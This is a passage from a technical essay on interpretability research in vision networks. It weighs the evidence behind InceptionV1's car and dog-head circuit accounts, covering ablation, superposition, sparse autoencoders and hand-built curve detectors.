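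However, their circuits do not explain a detector by its parts. Two linked units must share the photographs that activate them most strongly, which favours circuits that follow one concept through the network, such as blue tones that become blue scales. A wheel detector that responds most strongly to photographs of bicycles and trucks might not be linked to a car detector, even if the car detector depended on it.

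### When other routes hide a part

A part can contribute a lot and still look unimportant when removed, if other parts compensate for its loss. Researchers call this self-repair in language models, where later components change after an ablation in ways that partly restore the output. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found self-repair in several models but described it as imperfect and noisy.

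*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that removing components one at a time can miss backups. In GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, three heads do most of the name copying in a well-studied task, and eight others are known backups. Ranking heads by the damage from removing each one alone barely separated the backups from the rest, with an AUC of 0.60. Ranking them by how much more each head mattered once the three main heads were gone raised the AUC to 0.94.

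The obvious remedy for the car detector is to remove several parts at once. Suppose the network labels an image "car" whenever its car score is above 6, and five car-selective units in mixed4c each add 2 to that score. Removing any one unit leaves a score of 8 and the same label, so none of the five seems to matter. Removing three lowers the score to 4, and the network no longer labels the image "car".

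Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much apparent self-repair isn't a reaction to the ablation at all. In four language models, they varied a signal gradually instead of deleting it and measured how much each later component contributed to the answer. The contribution followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

where λ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 when it is absent and −1 when it is reversed. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Those 52 had been working against the signal all along, and removing it merely ended their opposition.

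The dog-head circuit has opposition of this kind in its weights, because the left- and right-facing pathways inhibit each other. The simplified model used earlier can illustrate the effect, with an inhibition strength of 0.5, right-facing evidence of 1 and stray left-facing evidence of 0.4. The right-facing pathway passes on 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and the left-facing one passes on nothing, so the combined unit gets 0.8. When the right-facing evidence is removed, the left-facing pathway passes on its 0.4. The combined unit's input therefore falls by only 0.4, half of what the right-facing pathway had supplied. The unit also now responds to a head facing the wrong way, which might cause some of the errors on Olah's slide.

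Vision networks also show self-repair. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* found compensation after removing blocks, and it depended on what the blocks computed, not just on the size of the disturbance. For the car account, recording the detector's sum before the final ReLU avoids most of this difficulty. Only the 24 intermediate units lie between mixed4b and 4c:447, so removing the wheels unit lowers the sum by about what that unit supplied, apart from the effect of any intermediate units that switch on or off. If the sum is 2 and the wheels unit contributed 5, removing it lowers the sum to about -3, but the activation after the ReLU falls only from 2 to 0, which hides more than half the loss.

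### What to put in place of a removed unit

A unit in a running network always has some value, so removing it means replacing that value with another. Zero is the simplest choice, but *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) warns that it is arbitrary and can push a model into a state that no ordinary input produces. Any damage might then come from the unusual state rather than the loss of the part. An experimenter can also use the unit's average or its activation on another input. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes the last option as probably the most principled, since every replacement value has actually occurred.

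These warnings come from language models, and they apply less strongly to InceptionV1. After a ReLU, zero is the value of a unit that isn't firing, which is the usual state of a wheel detector. Setting the detector to its average over photographs can be stranger, because it then responds faintly at every position, as if there were a trace of a wheel everywhere. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that in convolutional networks trained on small photographs, setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their averages.

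Setting a unit to zero can still produce an unnatural combination of activations. For a photograph of a car, training may never have produced a wheels unit at zero while the units for windows, bodywork, headlights and road were active. Rajaram and colleagues used activations from a photograph of a banana in their ablation. These are natural on their own but may add evidence for bananas, and one randomly chosen photograph may not be typical.

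The best replacement values for the wheels unit, 4b:373, may come from the same photograph with its wheels painted out, much as Żukowska and colleagues painted out whole objects. The experimenter would run the network on the edited photograph, copy only the grid of 4b:373 into a run on the original, and record the car detector, 4c:447. Setting the unit to zero removes all of its output, whereas this replacement removes only what depends on the wheels being visible. If zeroing the unit weakened the car detector much more than the replacement did, the detector would depend on the unit mostly for something other than wheels.

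## What changes when units are split into finer features

Even a careful ablation of the wheels unit isolates the effect of wheels only if the unit responds to nothing else. The explanation of the car detector requires two successive layers, mixed4b and mixed4c, to have units that each respond to a single feature. It can't extend to the next layer, mixed4d, because InceptionV1 spreads the car feature over units there that mainly detect dogs.

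No connection skips a block, so any evidence of cars that reaches the later layers has to pass through mixed4d. Yet the weights forward from 4c:447, a car detector, excite dog detectors, as if a car were evidence for a dog. Naming units and reading the weights between them gives a sensible account of the step from mixed4b to mixed4c, but not of the step from mixed4c to mixed4d.

Olah and colleagues think the mixing is in some sense deliberate. The network had already separated out cars in 4c:447 before mixing them with dogs, so trouble telling the two apart doesn't explain the mixing. Presumably, sharing units frees others for more important tasks. The weights alone don't show how strongly the dog units respond to a car when no dog is present, because the input from 4c:447 may not outweigh their biases and other inhibition. Some of the evidence of a car may also stay in the car-selective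 units that Rajaram and colleagues found there.

### Three features in two units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, explain how a network can store more features than it has units. It works if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. As an invented example, take a layer with a spaniel unit A and a terrier unit B, which stores "car" by turning on both. The next layer can recover all three features:

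$$\text{spaniel} = \max(0, A - B), \qquad \text{terrier} = \max(0, B - A), \qquad \text{car} = \max(0, A + B - 1)$$

| In the photograph | A | B | Spaniel | Terrier | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaniel | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Terrier | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Spaniel beside a car | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Spaniel and terrier together | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Spaniel, twice as strong | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

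The first three rows contain no errors, but the others do. Two dogs together produce the same activations as a car, so no later layer can distinguish them. The scheme therefore works well only if such photographs are rare. Olah and colleagues say that the real network can similarly recover the dog feature accurately as long as cars and dogs don't appear together.

More units make the errors smaller. If a car feature is spread evenly over *n* dog units, the cosine between its direction and that of any one dog unit is $1/\sqrt{n}$. This cosine, which would be 0 for no overlap and 1 for the same direction, is 0.71 for two units, 0.25 for 16 and 0.1 for 100. A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* exactly perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones.

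*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* emphasizes that a polysemantic unit isn't proof of superposition. Suppose cats give activations of (2, 1) in units A and B, and cars give (1, 2). Both units are polysemantic, but there are only two features, and a later layer can recover each of them exactly (the cat feature is one third of 2A − B). The same article cites a 2013 study of vision models in which individual units seemed no more interpretable than random combinations of units. That would undermine any explanation that relies on naming individual units, though the windows and wheels units may be more interpretable than average.

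### Twenty-five connections behind one weight

Unit 4e:55 responds to both cats and cars. Its feature visualizations show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, so Olah and colleagues rule out the possibility that it is detecting some subtle property that all three share.

Suppose an earlier unit responds to headlights and paws, and it excites 4e:55, which responds to car fronts, cat faces and cat legs. There are six possible connections between their meanings. Connecting headlights to car fronts or paws to cat legs makes sense, but connecting headlights to cat faces does not. The network has a single weight for all six, and 4e:55 outputs a single number, so a headlight raises the "cat face" response as much as the "car front" response. Later units have to resolve the ambiguity. Inspecting the weight can't show which of the six connections the network uses, and the problem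 is worse for two units with five meanings each, which have 25 possible connections.

Convolution makes this worse, because each connection may need its own spatial layout. For example, headlights belong at the left and right of a car's front, and paws belong at the bottom of a leg. The kernel is a compromise between these layouts, and a reader who knows only one of the meanings will mistake it for the layout of a single object.

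The car account is less affected by this problem because 4c:447 apparently has only one meaning. Even if the wheels unit had five meanings, the kernel between the two units would combine only five connections, instead of the 25 it would combine if both units had five meanings. From mixed4d onwards, the units at both ends of a kernel can have several meanings. Pruning can sometimes separate these meanings, as with the terriers and metal cylinders in AlexNet, but only if the researcher already knows which cases to look for.

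### How a sparse autoencoder replaces the units

A sparse autoencoder tries to find the cases without being told. It takes the activations of a layer at one position, *x*, and rewrites them as a sum of learned features:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature *i* (a list with one number per unit), $f_i(x)$ is how active the feature is, and *b* is a constant. An encoder computes the feature activities from *x*, and a decoder adds up the directions. Training makes the sum match *x* while keeping most features at zero, either by penalizing the total activity (an L1 penalty) or by keeping only the *k* most active features.

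In the spaniel and terrier example, the autoencoder could represent a car's activations of (1, 1) as one spaniel plus one terrier, with a total activity of 2. A dedicated car feature of unit length along the diagonal needs an activity of only 1.41, so the penalty favours it. But the autoencoder would also represent a photograph of a spaniel and a terrier as a car, because the layer gives both images the same activations.

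Olah and colleagues' definition of a circuit already allows for connections between combinations of units. Let $W(d)$ be the table of expanded weights at offset *d* between two layers, and let $e_j$ be the encoder weights of feature *j* in the later one. The connection from feature *i* is then

$$c_{ij}(d) = e_j^{\top}\, W(d)\, v_i$$

The connection between two features is the sum of the weights between all pairs of units, each multiplied by how much the two units matter to their respective features. Suppose the previous layer's car detector excites A and B with a weight of 1 each. The car formula above adds A and B, so the connection from car to car is 1 + 1 = 2. The spaniel formula subtracts B from A, so the connection from car to spaniel is 1 − 1 = 0. Cars therefore excite the spaniel unit but not the spaniel feature, which may explain the apparent nonsense in mixed4d.

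A spaniel detector that excites only A still has a connection of 1 to the car feature. This connection is an interference weight, and only the bias of −1 keeps an ordinary spaniel from activating the car feature. Olah, Turner and Conerly regard such weights as a central obstacle to describing circuits that hold for every input. They say avoiding these weights was the main reason for working with attribution graphs, which trace contributions on one example at a time.

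The formula also leaves out more than the unit account does. A unit's input is a weighted sum taken before any ReLU except the one at the bottleneck, but the path between two features also passes through the ReLU of every unit that carries them. If other inputs keep unit A below zero, the car detector's contribution to A may have no effect. Splitting units into features therefore lets us label each end of a connection more precisely, but it makes the weight between them less exact.

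### Learned features in InceptionV1

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained autoencoders on the network's early layers, up to mixed3b. The units of mixed3b include a well-studied family of curve detectors, but none for curves at some orientations. Gorton found features that detect curves at several of the missing orientations, and tested them on artificial curves of varying orientation and radius. These tests are better evidence than a set of photographs that look alike, because the experimenter controls what changes between images.

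The autoencoder split some familiar units into separate features. Unit 3b:376, which responds to object boundaries and prefers fur on one side, seems to split into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one at the same orientation. Unit 3b:359, which responds to curves in two very different orientations, split mainly into a detector for each curve and a third feature that still responded to both.

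Gorton suspected that the third feature, the double-curve one, was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with stronger L1 penalties. The double-curve feature weakened and the single-curve features grew stronger. This supports the suspicion, but it also shows that the features found depend on a setting the researcher chooses, so someone who expected a double curve could have stopped at the weaker penalty.

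Gorton first trained the mixed3b autoencoder on only the 5×5 branch to save computation, assuming that each feature would stay within one branch. Later autoencoders trained on the whole layer showed that many features spread across branches. The most concentrated feature had about 80 percent of its positive weight in the 5×5 branch. Mixed4e looked similar in preliminary tests, while most mixed5b features were spread more widely. If the same is true of mixed4c, a full car feature could combine 4c:447 with units from branches whose kernels are smaller or have no spatial layout of their own, and the three published kernels would describe only the feature's 5×5 part.

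According to Bozoukov, Gorton also extracted interpretable features from the polysemantic units of mixed5b and traced a circuit from mixed5a in a 2024 blog post. Bozoukov covered the layers in between, mixed4a to mixed4e, which include the layers described in the car and dog-head accounts. His autoencoders have 16 features per unit, or 8,192 for mixed4b, and keep 32 features active at each position.

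An account of 4c:447 in terms of the autoencoder's features would therefore start from 204,800 weights (8,192 features × 25 positions) instead of 12,800. But at most 800 of them (32 × 25) could contribute on any one photograph, so an account of the unit's response to a single photograph could be shorter.

Bozoukov's example circuit begins with two mixed4b features, one for animals facing left and one for animals facing right. Both feed a mixed4c feature for animal faces, which feeds three mixed4d features, one for dogs with fluffy white fur and two for dog legs. The step from mixed4b to mixed4c is a union over the two orientations, as in the dog-head account. It is encouraging that the same pattern appears in learned features found without starting from the 2020 units.

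The match is loose, however. Bozoukov describes the orientation features of these layers as responding to animals that face one way or that stand on one side of the picture. Mirroring an animal in place, and then moving it without mirroring, would test these two properties separately. He gives no kernels or connection strengths for the circuit. The second step also doesn't fit the idea that parts build up to wholes, since a face feature feeds leg features. Perhaps a face is good evidence that the furry thing below it is a leg.

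One of his two methods for linking features may also link the wrong ones. It finds the activation vector most related to a feature and removes that vector. It then finds the vector in the next layer that changes most and picks the feature closest to it. An activation vector holds all the units at a position, so removing it removes up to 32 active features, and the change in the next layer may be due to any of them.

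The claim that the circuit stays in the 5×5 branches is also uncertain. Bozoukov says that about 40 percent of the mixed4c feature's norm (its length) comes from the 5×5 branch, which has 64 of the 512 units. If he divided the length of the 5×5 part by the total length, a feature spread evenly over all the units would score $\sqrt{64/512}$, or 35 percent, so 40 percent would be weak evidence of concentration. If he used squared lengths, an even spread would score 12.5 percent, and 40 percent would be a clear concentration.

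Neither researcher appears to have traced the car feature into mixed4d. The obvious test of the superposition explanation would be to train an autoencoder on mixed4d, look for a feature that fires for cars and uses dog units, and check that 4c:447 connects strongly to that feature but has near-zero connections to the dog features.

### Feature circuits in vision transformers

The fullest measurements come from vision transformers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) trains autoencoders on the residual stream, the running total of layer outputs, at every layer of three such models. In every layer, people who didn't know which were which rated the learned features as more interpretable than the units. Interpretability ratings were lowest in the middle layers, which have features for things like vanishing points or the space between two objects.

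To build a circuit, the researchers start from a category's score or a single feature and work backwards, keeping the *k* most important features in each layer. The importance of a link from feature *u* to feature *d* is

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u')$$

where *m* is the target and $u'$ is the median activity of *u* across the dataset. They built circuits in the same way from units and compared the two on 1,500 photographs. The figures are faithfulness in percent, averaged over circuit sizes, with anything above 100 counted as 100.

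| | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Chosen units | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| Chosen features | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |

That is a large gain, but it may not carry over to InceptionV1. A transformer's running total doesn't pass through a ReLU, so little in training pushes features to line up with its individual coordinates. Each unit in InceptionV1 has its own ReLU, which makes a single unit more likely to be meaningful.

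Two of the circuits resemble known ones. A detector of upper-half curves in the ViT draws on simpler curve and line detectors, which in turn draw on colour contrasts, much as in InceptionV1. A feature for the left side of an object draws on detectors of position in the image, which become broader from one layer to the next, and on an error term, which is what the autoencoder failed to explain. Because error terms count as nodes, a circuit can be faithful even if some of its nodes have no identifiable meaning.

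The closest parallel to the car account is a circuit for freight cars, in which the final "freight car" feature combines features for a container, a wheel and graffiti. Graffiti isn't part of a freight car, but it often appears on them in ImageNet, so someone looking only for sensible parts might have missed it. When the researchers removed one such misleading feature for each of seven categories, the network got better at telling the real object from pictures with only the misleading cue (the AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904), and overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points.

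These circuits do not capture how parts are arranged, though, because the method averages each feature over all image patches. A wheel above the container would count the same as a wheel below it. When the researchers removed the circuit's features in one layer, the activity of its features in later layers fell by a little over half on average (54.5 percent in the ViT). Much of the input to a later feature therefore seems to come from outside the circuit, even where the circuit reproduces the category score almost perfectly.

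### Parts of aircraft

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features that represent aircraft parts in a ConvNeXt-Tiny convolutional network that sorts aircraft into 70 families with 92 percent accuracy. A sparse autoencoder turned the 768 units of the network's last stage into 8,192 features. Sharma picked eight that seemed to respond to aircraft parts, such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings, and tested each on the 50 image patches that activated it most.

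| Intervention | Drop in the correct category's score | Same, for a random patch or feature | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur the patch | 0.478 | 0.080 | 1.5% |
| Blur the patch and its neighbours | 4.503 | 1.074 | 22% |
| Suppress the feature at that position | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0% |
| Suppress the feature everywhere | 0.098 | 0.000 | 0% |

So the features are active in places that matter, but the network barely depends on any single feature. Blurring a patch and its neighbours affects up to 9 of the image's 49 patches, along with every other feature active there. Suppressing a feature at a single position has a tiny effect partly because the network averages over all 49 positions before classifying. Sharma attributes the rest to the evidence being spread over many features. The random features are a weak control, since most features are presumably inactive on a given patch,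 and suppressing an inactive feature changes nothing.

The features' names are also approximate. The landing-gear feature sometimes fired for engines, and all 50 of its strongest patches came from Boeing 737s, so "something low on a 737" would describe it about as well. Two features responded to cabin windows, one mostly on business jets and one on airliners. Splitting units can thus produce features that cover more than one part, but mainly on one kind of object. If the windows unit of mixed4b split this way, the explanation of the car detector might need several window features, each tied to a kind of car.

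### What the cleaner names cost

A network's units are fixed once it is trained, but two autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different features. *Aligned Training* (2026) measures this difference in a language model by matching each feature of one autoencoder to its nearest neighbour in another and averaging the cosine similarities. Standard autoencoders that differ only in their random starting point often learn substantially different features.

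Differences between training runs may do only limited damage to an explanation based on finer features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the features that recur across runs carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Those that don't recur have little effect individually and tend to fall within groups of directions that do. For a car detector, one run might divide windows into windscreens and side windows, while another divides them into light and dark ones. The total contribution of the window features could still be much the same, so it would be safer to explain the detector by "window features" as a group than by a single learned feature.

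Autoencoders also leave part of the activation unexplained. The residual replacement study accepted up to 15 percent unexplained variance, which corresponds to a typical error of up to 39 percent of the activation's standard deviation. The unit accounts were weakest on the long tail of small weights, and part of that tail's contribution could end up in this error instead of being explained.

Transcoders address a different weakness of sparse autoencoders, which, according to *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), don't cleanly show how one feature causes another. An autoencoder reproduces a layer's activations, whereas a transcoder learns to imitate the computation from a block's input to its output, so its features can stand in for the block. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues trained a version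 that also draws on all earlier layers. It explained 85 to 95 percent of the variance on average, depending on the network, images and settings. In one 12-layer network, the best version explained almost all the variance in the first and last layers but only about 86 percent in layers 7 to 9. If errors also peak partway through InceptionV1, they would be largest in the layers where object detectors form.

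Someone still has to name the finer features. Gorton and Bozoukov looked at photographs across the full range of activation, which avoids the main weakness of relying on top examples, while Sharma looked at only the top 50. In *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) also call for controlled interventions on features, because a coherent set of images doesn't show that a feature affects anything.

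*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* names transcoder features by correlating their activity with labelled concepts across a whole set of icons. For each picture, it then drops the labels of any concepts that aren't present, so a feature that responds to both red things and circles is labelled only "red" in a picture without circles. This makes each circuit easier to read, but a reader who sees only the finished diagram can't tell that the feature is polysemantic.

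## What a complete mechanism looks like and where the object accounts fall short

Finer features can give the parts of a detector clearer names, but naming the parts does not produce a working detector. In InceptionV1, ten units in mixed3b each respond to curved lines and boundaries at their own orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out from the weights how the network assembles these units. They then used the same ideas to write a second network from scratch and compared the two. This is the closest to a complete explanation of any units in InceptionV1, so it is a fair standard for the car and dog-head accounts.

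### Writing a curve detector by hand

The learned circuit that detects curves runs through five layers, starting from the pixels. Early units called Gabor filters respond to an edge or stripe at one orientation. They feed rough line detectors, which feed better line detectors and early curve detectors. Those feed the ten curve detectors.

In the steps that build both lines and curves, the kernel from an input unit has positive weights where the tangent to the line or curve matches the direction that the input unit prefers. For example, Olah and colleagues show that the positive weights from an early curve detector to a full one with the same orientation form an arc, surrounded by zeros and small negative weights. Early curve detectors with the opposite orientation inhibit the full detector all along the arc.

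Rotating the input unit and the output unit together rotates the kernel between them, so the rule covers every orientation at once. If α and β are the orientations of the two units and $R_\rho$ is a rotation by the angle ρ, then

$$w_{\alpha\beta}(d) \approx w_{\alpha+\rho,\;\beta+\rho}(R_\rho\, d)$$

The match is only approximate, because a 5×5 grid of weights fits exactly onto itself only after quarter turns. If ten early curve detectors (an invented number) fed ten full ones, 100 kernels would connect them, but we would have only about ten patterns to understand. The Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah's digest of AI safety research, puts the whole circuit at around 50,000 parameters and estimates that this kind of symmetry leaves about one-fiftieth as much to understand, the equivalent of roughly 1,000 parameters.

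Olah wrote the new network's weights without looking at those of the original. A small Python program filled them in for hundreds of units, and Cammarata later expanded on the result. A network made this way contains only what its author understood well enough to put into code. A pruned circuit, by contrast, keeps trained weights and may work because of details in them that nobody has noticed.

Cammarata and colleagues then drew artificial curves and recorded how both networks responded. The hand-written units' responses approximated those of the learned units across a range of radii and orientations. *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in the study of networks' internal workings, adds that inserting the hand-coded units into InceptionV1 mostly recovered the original performance.

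"Mostly" is hard to interpret without knowing how much accuracy the network loses without curve detectors. Suppose its accuracy is normally 89 percent, falls to 86 percent without them and reaches 88 percent with the hand-written ones. The repaired network has 99 percent of its normal accuracy but has regained only two thirds of what it lost.

The clearest gap is that the hand-written detectors, unlike the learned ones, handle changes in colour and texture poorly. Photographs vary widely in both, so the match would probably be worse on photographs than on drawn curves. The failure also suggests that some of the connections Olah left out make the learned detectors tolerant of these changes, which is a likely function for part of the long tail of small weights.

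The learned units themselves are also not fully explained. Besides curves, they respond to short lines perpendicular to the curve, and there are several competing explanations of why. Barely visible changes in a drawn curve can shift their activations by several standard deviations. For unit 3b:379, one researcher sorted more than 800 images without seeing the activations. The images he labelled as curves or imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of the unit's average output. Many of the others turned out to contain faint curves he had missed, but even the best-understood detector responds to more than clear curves.

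### Seven arguments for a detector

Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that the curve detectors really detect curves. They describe these as a general toolkit, so we can ask how many of them anyone has made for the object detectors.

| Argument | Curve detectors | Car detector (4c:447) | Dog-head units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Optimized images reliably contain curves | Done | Done |
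| Dataset examples | Strong responses to curves at the right orientation, moderate ones to imperfect curves | Partly: a later search found the unit active on photographs of cars | Done |
| Synthetic examples | Drawn curves of varied orientation, curvature and background | None published | Suggested, with no results |
| Joint tuning | As a photograph rotates, one detector stops firing and the next starts | None published | None published |
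| Implementation | The weights show how lines and early curves form a curve | Done for the last step | Done for several steps |
| Use | Later units for circles, spirals and 3D curvature draw on them | Partly: dog detectors in the next layer draw on it | Partly: shown for units within the circuit |
| Hand-written circuit | Done | Not done | Not done |

The missing entries are mostly experiments in which the researcher chooses the images or the weights. Feature visualization and top dataset examples show what activates a unit most strongly, and the largest weights show its strongest connections. These methods are good for suggesting an account but less likely to reveal that it is wrong. An experiment can contradict the account if the unit responds to a curve drawn at the wrong orientation, or if a detector rebuilt from the account doesn't work.

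Inspecting the weights stays easy for high-level units, but writing a circuit by hand does not, and for a car it may be the hardest of the seven methods to carry out. Olah and colleagues expected the last three methods, which rely on circuits and include these two, to stay easy while some of the others became laborious.

The argument from use also fits 4c:447 poorly. It supports the curve detectors because the later units that use them involve curves. By the same standard, 4c:447's connection to dog detectors should raise some doubt about whether it is a car detector. Olah and colleagues attribute the connection to superposition. That may be right, but then the connection can't also count as evidence that the unit detects cars.

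Even all seven arguments together would not make an account complete. Olah and colleagues conclude that curves cause the curve detectors to fire, that each detector prefers its own orientation, and that anything else that excites them is either rare or does so only weakly. But they acknowledge that they don't understand the role of many smaller weights.

### Why a car is harder to rebuild

A car detector written by hand from the pixels up would need eight layers instead of five, and the three extra ones are harder to describe. Unit 4a:406, for example, is better described as a detector of tilted circles, because in photographs it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. Without the photographs, it looks like a detector of upward-facing curves with confusing responses at two other angles. Anyone writing a wheels unit by hand would have to make many judgements like this about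 its inputs, and a mistake in any of them would carry forward to the car detector.

The car and dog-head detectors also have less symmetry to exploit than curve detectors. Rotational symmetry reduces the work on curves about 50-fold. The mirror symmetry of the dog-head circuit can at most halve the work, and no comparable symmetry is known for the car detector.

Test images are also harder to make for cars than for curves. Two numbers, orientation and radius, generate a wide range of curves, and 50 values of each give 2,500 drawings. A car varies in viewing angle, elevation, size, body type, paint, lighting and how much of it is hidden. Ten values of each would require ten million pictures, even with a single background. Near misses are easier to draw for curves too, because an angle can be gradually rounded into an arc, and the curve detectors respond more strongly as it is rounded. There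 is no equally natural series of pictures from a car to something that isn't one.

However, it isn't necessary to start from the pixels. An experimenter could keep the learned units of mixed4b and write only the last step by hand, directly from the published description:

$$\hat y(p) = \max\Big(0,\; \hat b + \sum_{i \in \{\text{windows, body, wheels}\}} \;\sum_{d} a_{i,\,\text{row}(d)}\; x_i(p+d)\Big)$$

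Each of the three inputs has one weight per row of its kernel, and all five weights within a row are equal. With the bias, this gives 16 numbers instead of 12,800 expanded weights. The account determines most of the signs, and the sizes could be fitted to a set of photographs. Comparing $\hat y$ with the real activations on new photographs would then show how well any detector of the described kind can match 4c:447. A pruning test would be more lenient because it would keep the learned kernels of the three inputs, which may contain detail that "windows at the top, wheels at the bottom" leaves out.

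This would test only the last step. If the rebuilt unit matched the original, nobody would yet know how the network recognizes a wheel.

### Mechanism sketches

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about when a description of parts counts as an explanation. Rabiza (2026) applies their work to neural networks in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI). According to Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), a mechanism consists of entities and activities organized so that together they produce the phenomenon, with conditions under which it starts and finishes. Craver (2007) holds that a mechanistic explanation should include every causally relevant part and operation, without gaps or placeholders. A description that leaves some of these out is called a mechanism sketch.

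The car account has entities (three units in mixed4b), activities (exciting and inhibiting) and an organization (windows above, wheels below). It leaves out the bias, the strengths of the inputs, the 24 intermediate units and the other 509 units of mixed4b. "Wheel detector" is also a placeholder because it names what a unit does without describing how. By Craver's standard, both the car and dog-head accounts are sketches. The dog-head account has more parts but also omits the direct routes that bypass the left- and right-facing units.

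Machamer and colleagues allow an explanation to stop at components that a field regards as basic or unproblematic. A filter that responds to an edge in the pixels is a reasonable stopping point, because we can understand its weights by looking at them. A wheel detector still needs explaining, because how a network recognizes a wheel is the same kind of question as how it recognizes a car.

Rabiza's example of a successful mechanistic explanation in image recognition is the curve circuit. Cammarata and colleagues divided the early units into families, traced which families feed which, and then recombined them in a hand-written working model. Rabiza concludes that their account accurately reflects how the circuit is organized because the hand-written detectors resemble the learned ones. The conclusion is sound because Cammarata and colleagues also derived their account from the learned weights.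 Resemblance alone can't establish it, since a quite different algorithm might respond to drawn curves in the same way.

Rabiza calls functional accounts of neural networks "mechanism sketches" for a different reason: they leave out the physical hardware. That omission does no harm here, because a car detector computes the same thing on any chip. Leaving out 509 inputs matters more, because they are the same kind of part as the three the account includes, and any of them could change the result.

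The philosopher Kathleen Creel argued in 2020 that a map of a network's parts isn't enough to make it understandable when the parts are tiny, simple and numerous, as neurons are. Rabiza discusses her argument and replies that researchers can find larger parts, such as circuits and patterns of activation. The curve families support his reply, because one rule covers thousands of weights. The car account, by contrast, has few parts mainly because it leaves most of them out.

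### From relevant parts to their roles

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) try to set out the steps between an observation and a claim about a mechanism. They recommend treating the choice of unit, feature or circuit as a hypothesis, then asking whether the network uses the information found there, what role each part plays, how the roles depend on one another, and what stays the same in other conditions or networks. The method of measurement affects the answer at every step.

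Their distinction between causal relevance and causal role is the most useful one for the car account. Switching off a part can show that it matters, but several roles may be consistent with the same loss. The windows unit could supply evidence that a car is present, and it could also stop 4c:447 from firing between two cars in traffic. Removing the unit should mostly lower the response to single cars if its main role is to supply evidence, and mostly raise the response between cars if its main role is to prevent false alarms. Measuring only how often the network gets the label right would not reveal this difference.

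A neuroscience example from Hu and colleagues suggests a better test of the dog-head circuit. In mice, both halves of a brain area that plans movements are active before the animal moves. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity was disturbed but soon recovered. When they silenced both, activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. So each half could maintain the plan, and the connection between them let one restore the other, which silencing only one half could not have shown.

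Researchers could remove the left- and right-facing pathways in the same way, separately and together. In the earlier numerical example of mutual inhibition, removing the pathway that matches the head's direction cut the input to the combined unit from 0.8 to 0.4. Removing both would leave only the input from the direct routes. Removing the opposite pathway would raise the input to 1, because nothing would inhibit the matching one. If the unit only detected a jumble of head parts, there would be no reason to expect its response to rise, so a rise would be good evidence for the published circuit.

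Hu and colleagues warn against treating an interpretable unit as a mechanism just because a method has revealed it. Neuroscientists once offered single cells that respond to faces as an answer to how the brain recognizes objects. Later experiments showed that regions containing such cells affect face perception, but did not show what those regions compute. Research on image classifiers has followed a similar path, and work on the car detector is at about the stage neuroscience was at when researchers treated face cells as the whole answer.

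### Discovery before measurement

Olah and colleagues anticipated the complaint that their work was too qualitative. They point to the early microscope, which was little used for about fifty years until Robert Hooke published drawings of what he saw through one, including the first picture of a cell. The discovery of cells was a qualitative result, and it changed biology. They compare the study of neural networks to a science that hasn't yet agreed on its objects, methods or standards. In such a science, insisting on a benchmark too early could mean measuring the wrong thing.

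That is a good defence of publishing the car and dog-head accounts in March 2020, but a weaker reason to keep treating them as established. According to the same article, Theodor Schwann made three claims about cells in 1839. Two survived, but the third, about how cells form, was badly wrong, and drawings didn't show which claims were true.

Olah and colleagues also argue that their claims about circuits can be falsified by editing weights. If a circuit is small enough, the effect of an edit can be predicted mathematically. The tradeoff, as they acknowledge, is that each claim covers much less than the behaviour of the whole network.

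A claim can be falsifiable without having survived a test, though. Leavitt and Morcos argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) that relying on intuition, including intuition about what single units mean, had sometimes produced an illusion of progress, and that an intuition should be the start of a testable hypothesis. In their 2026 survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues cite several more recent calls for claims that are both falsifiable and reproducible.

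### Separating explanation from narration

An account explains a unit only to the extent that it rules out possible results, however sensible its parts sound. The car and dog-head accounts rule out more than critics sometimes acknowledge, but few of their predictions have been tested.

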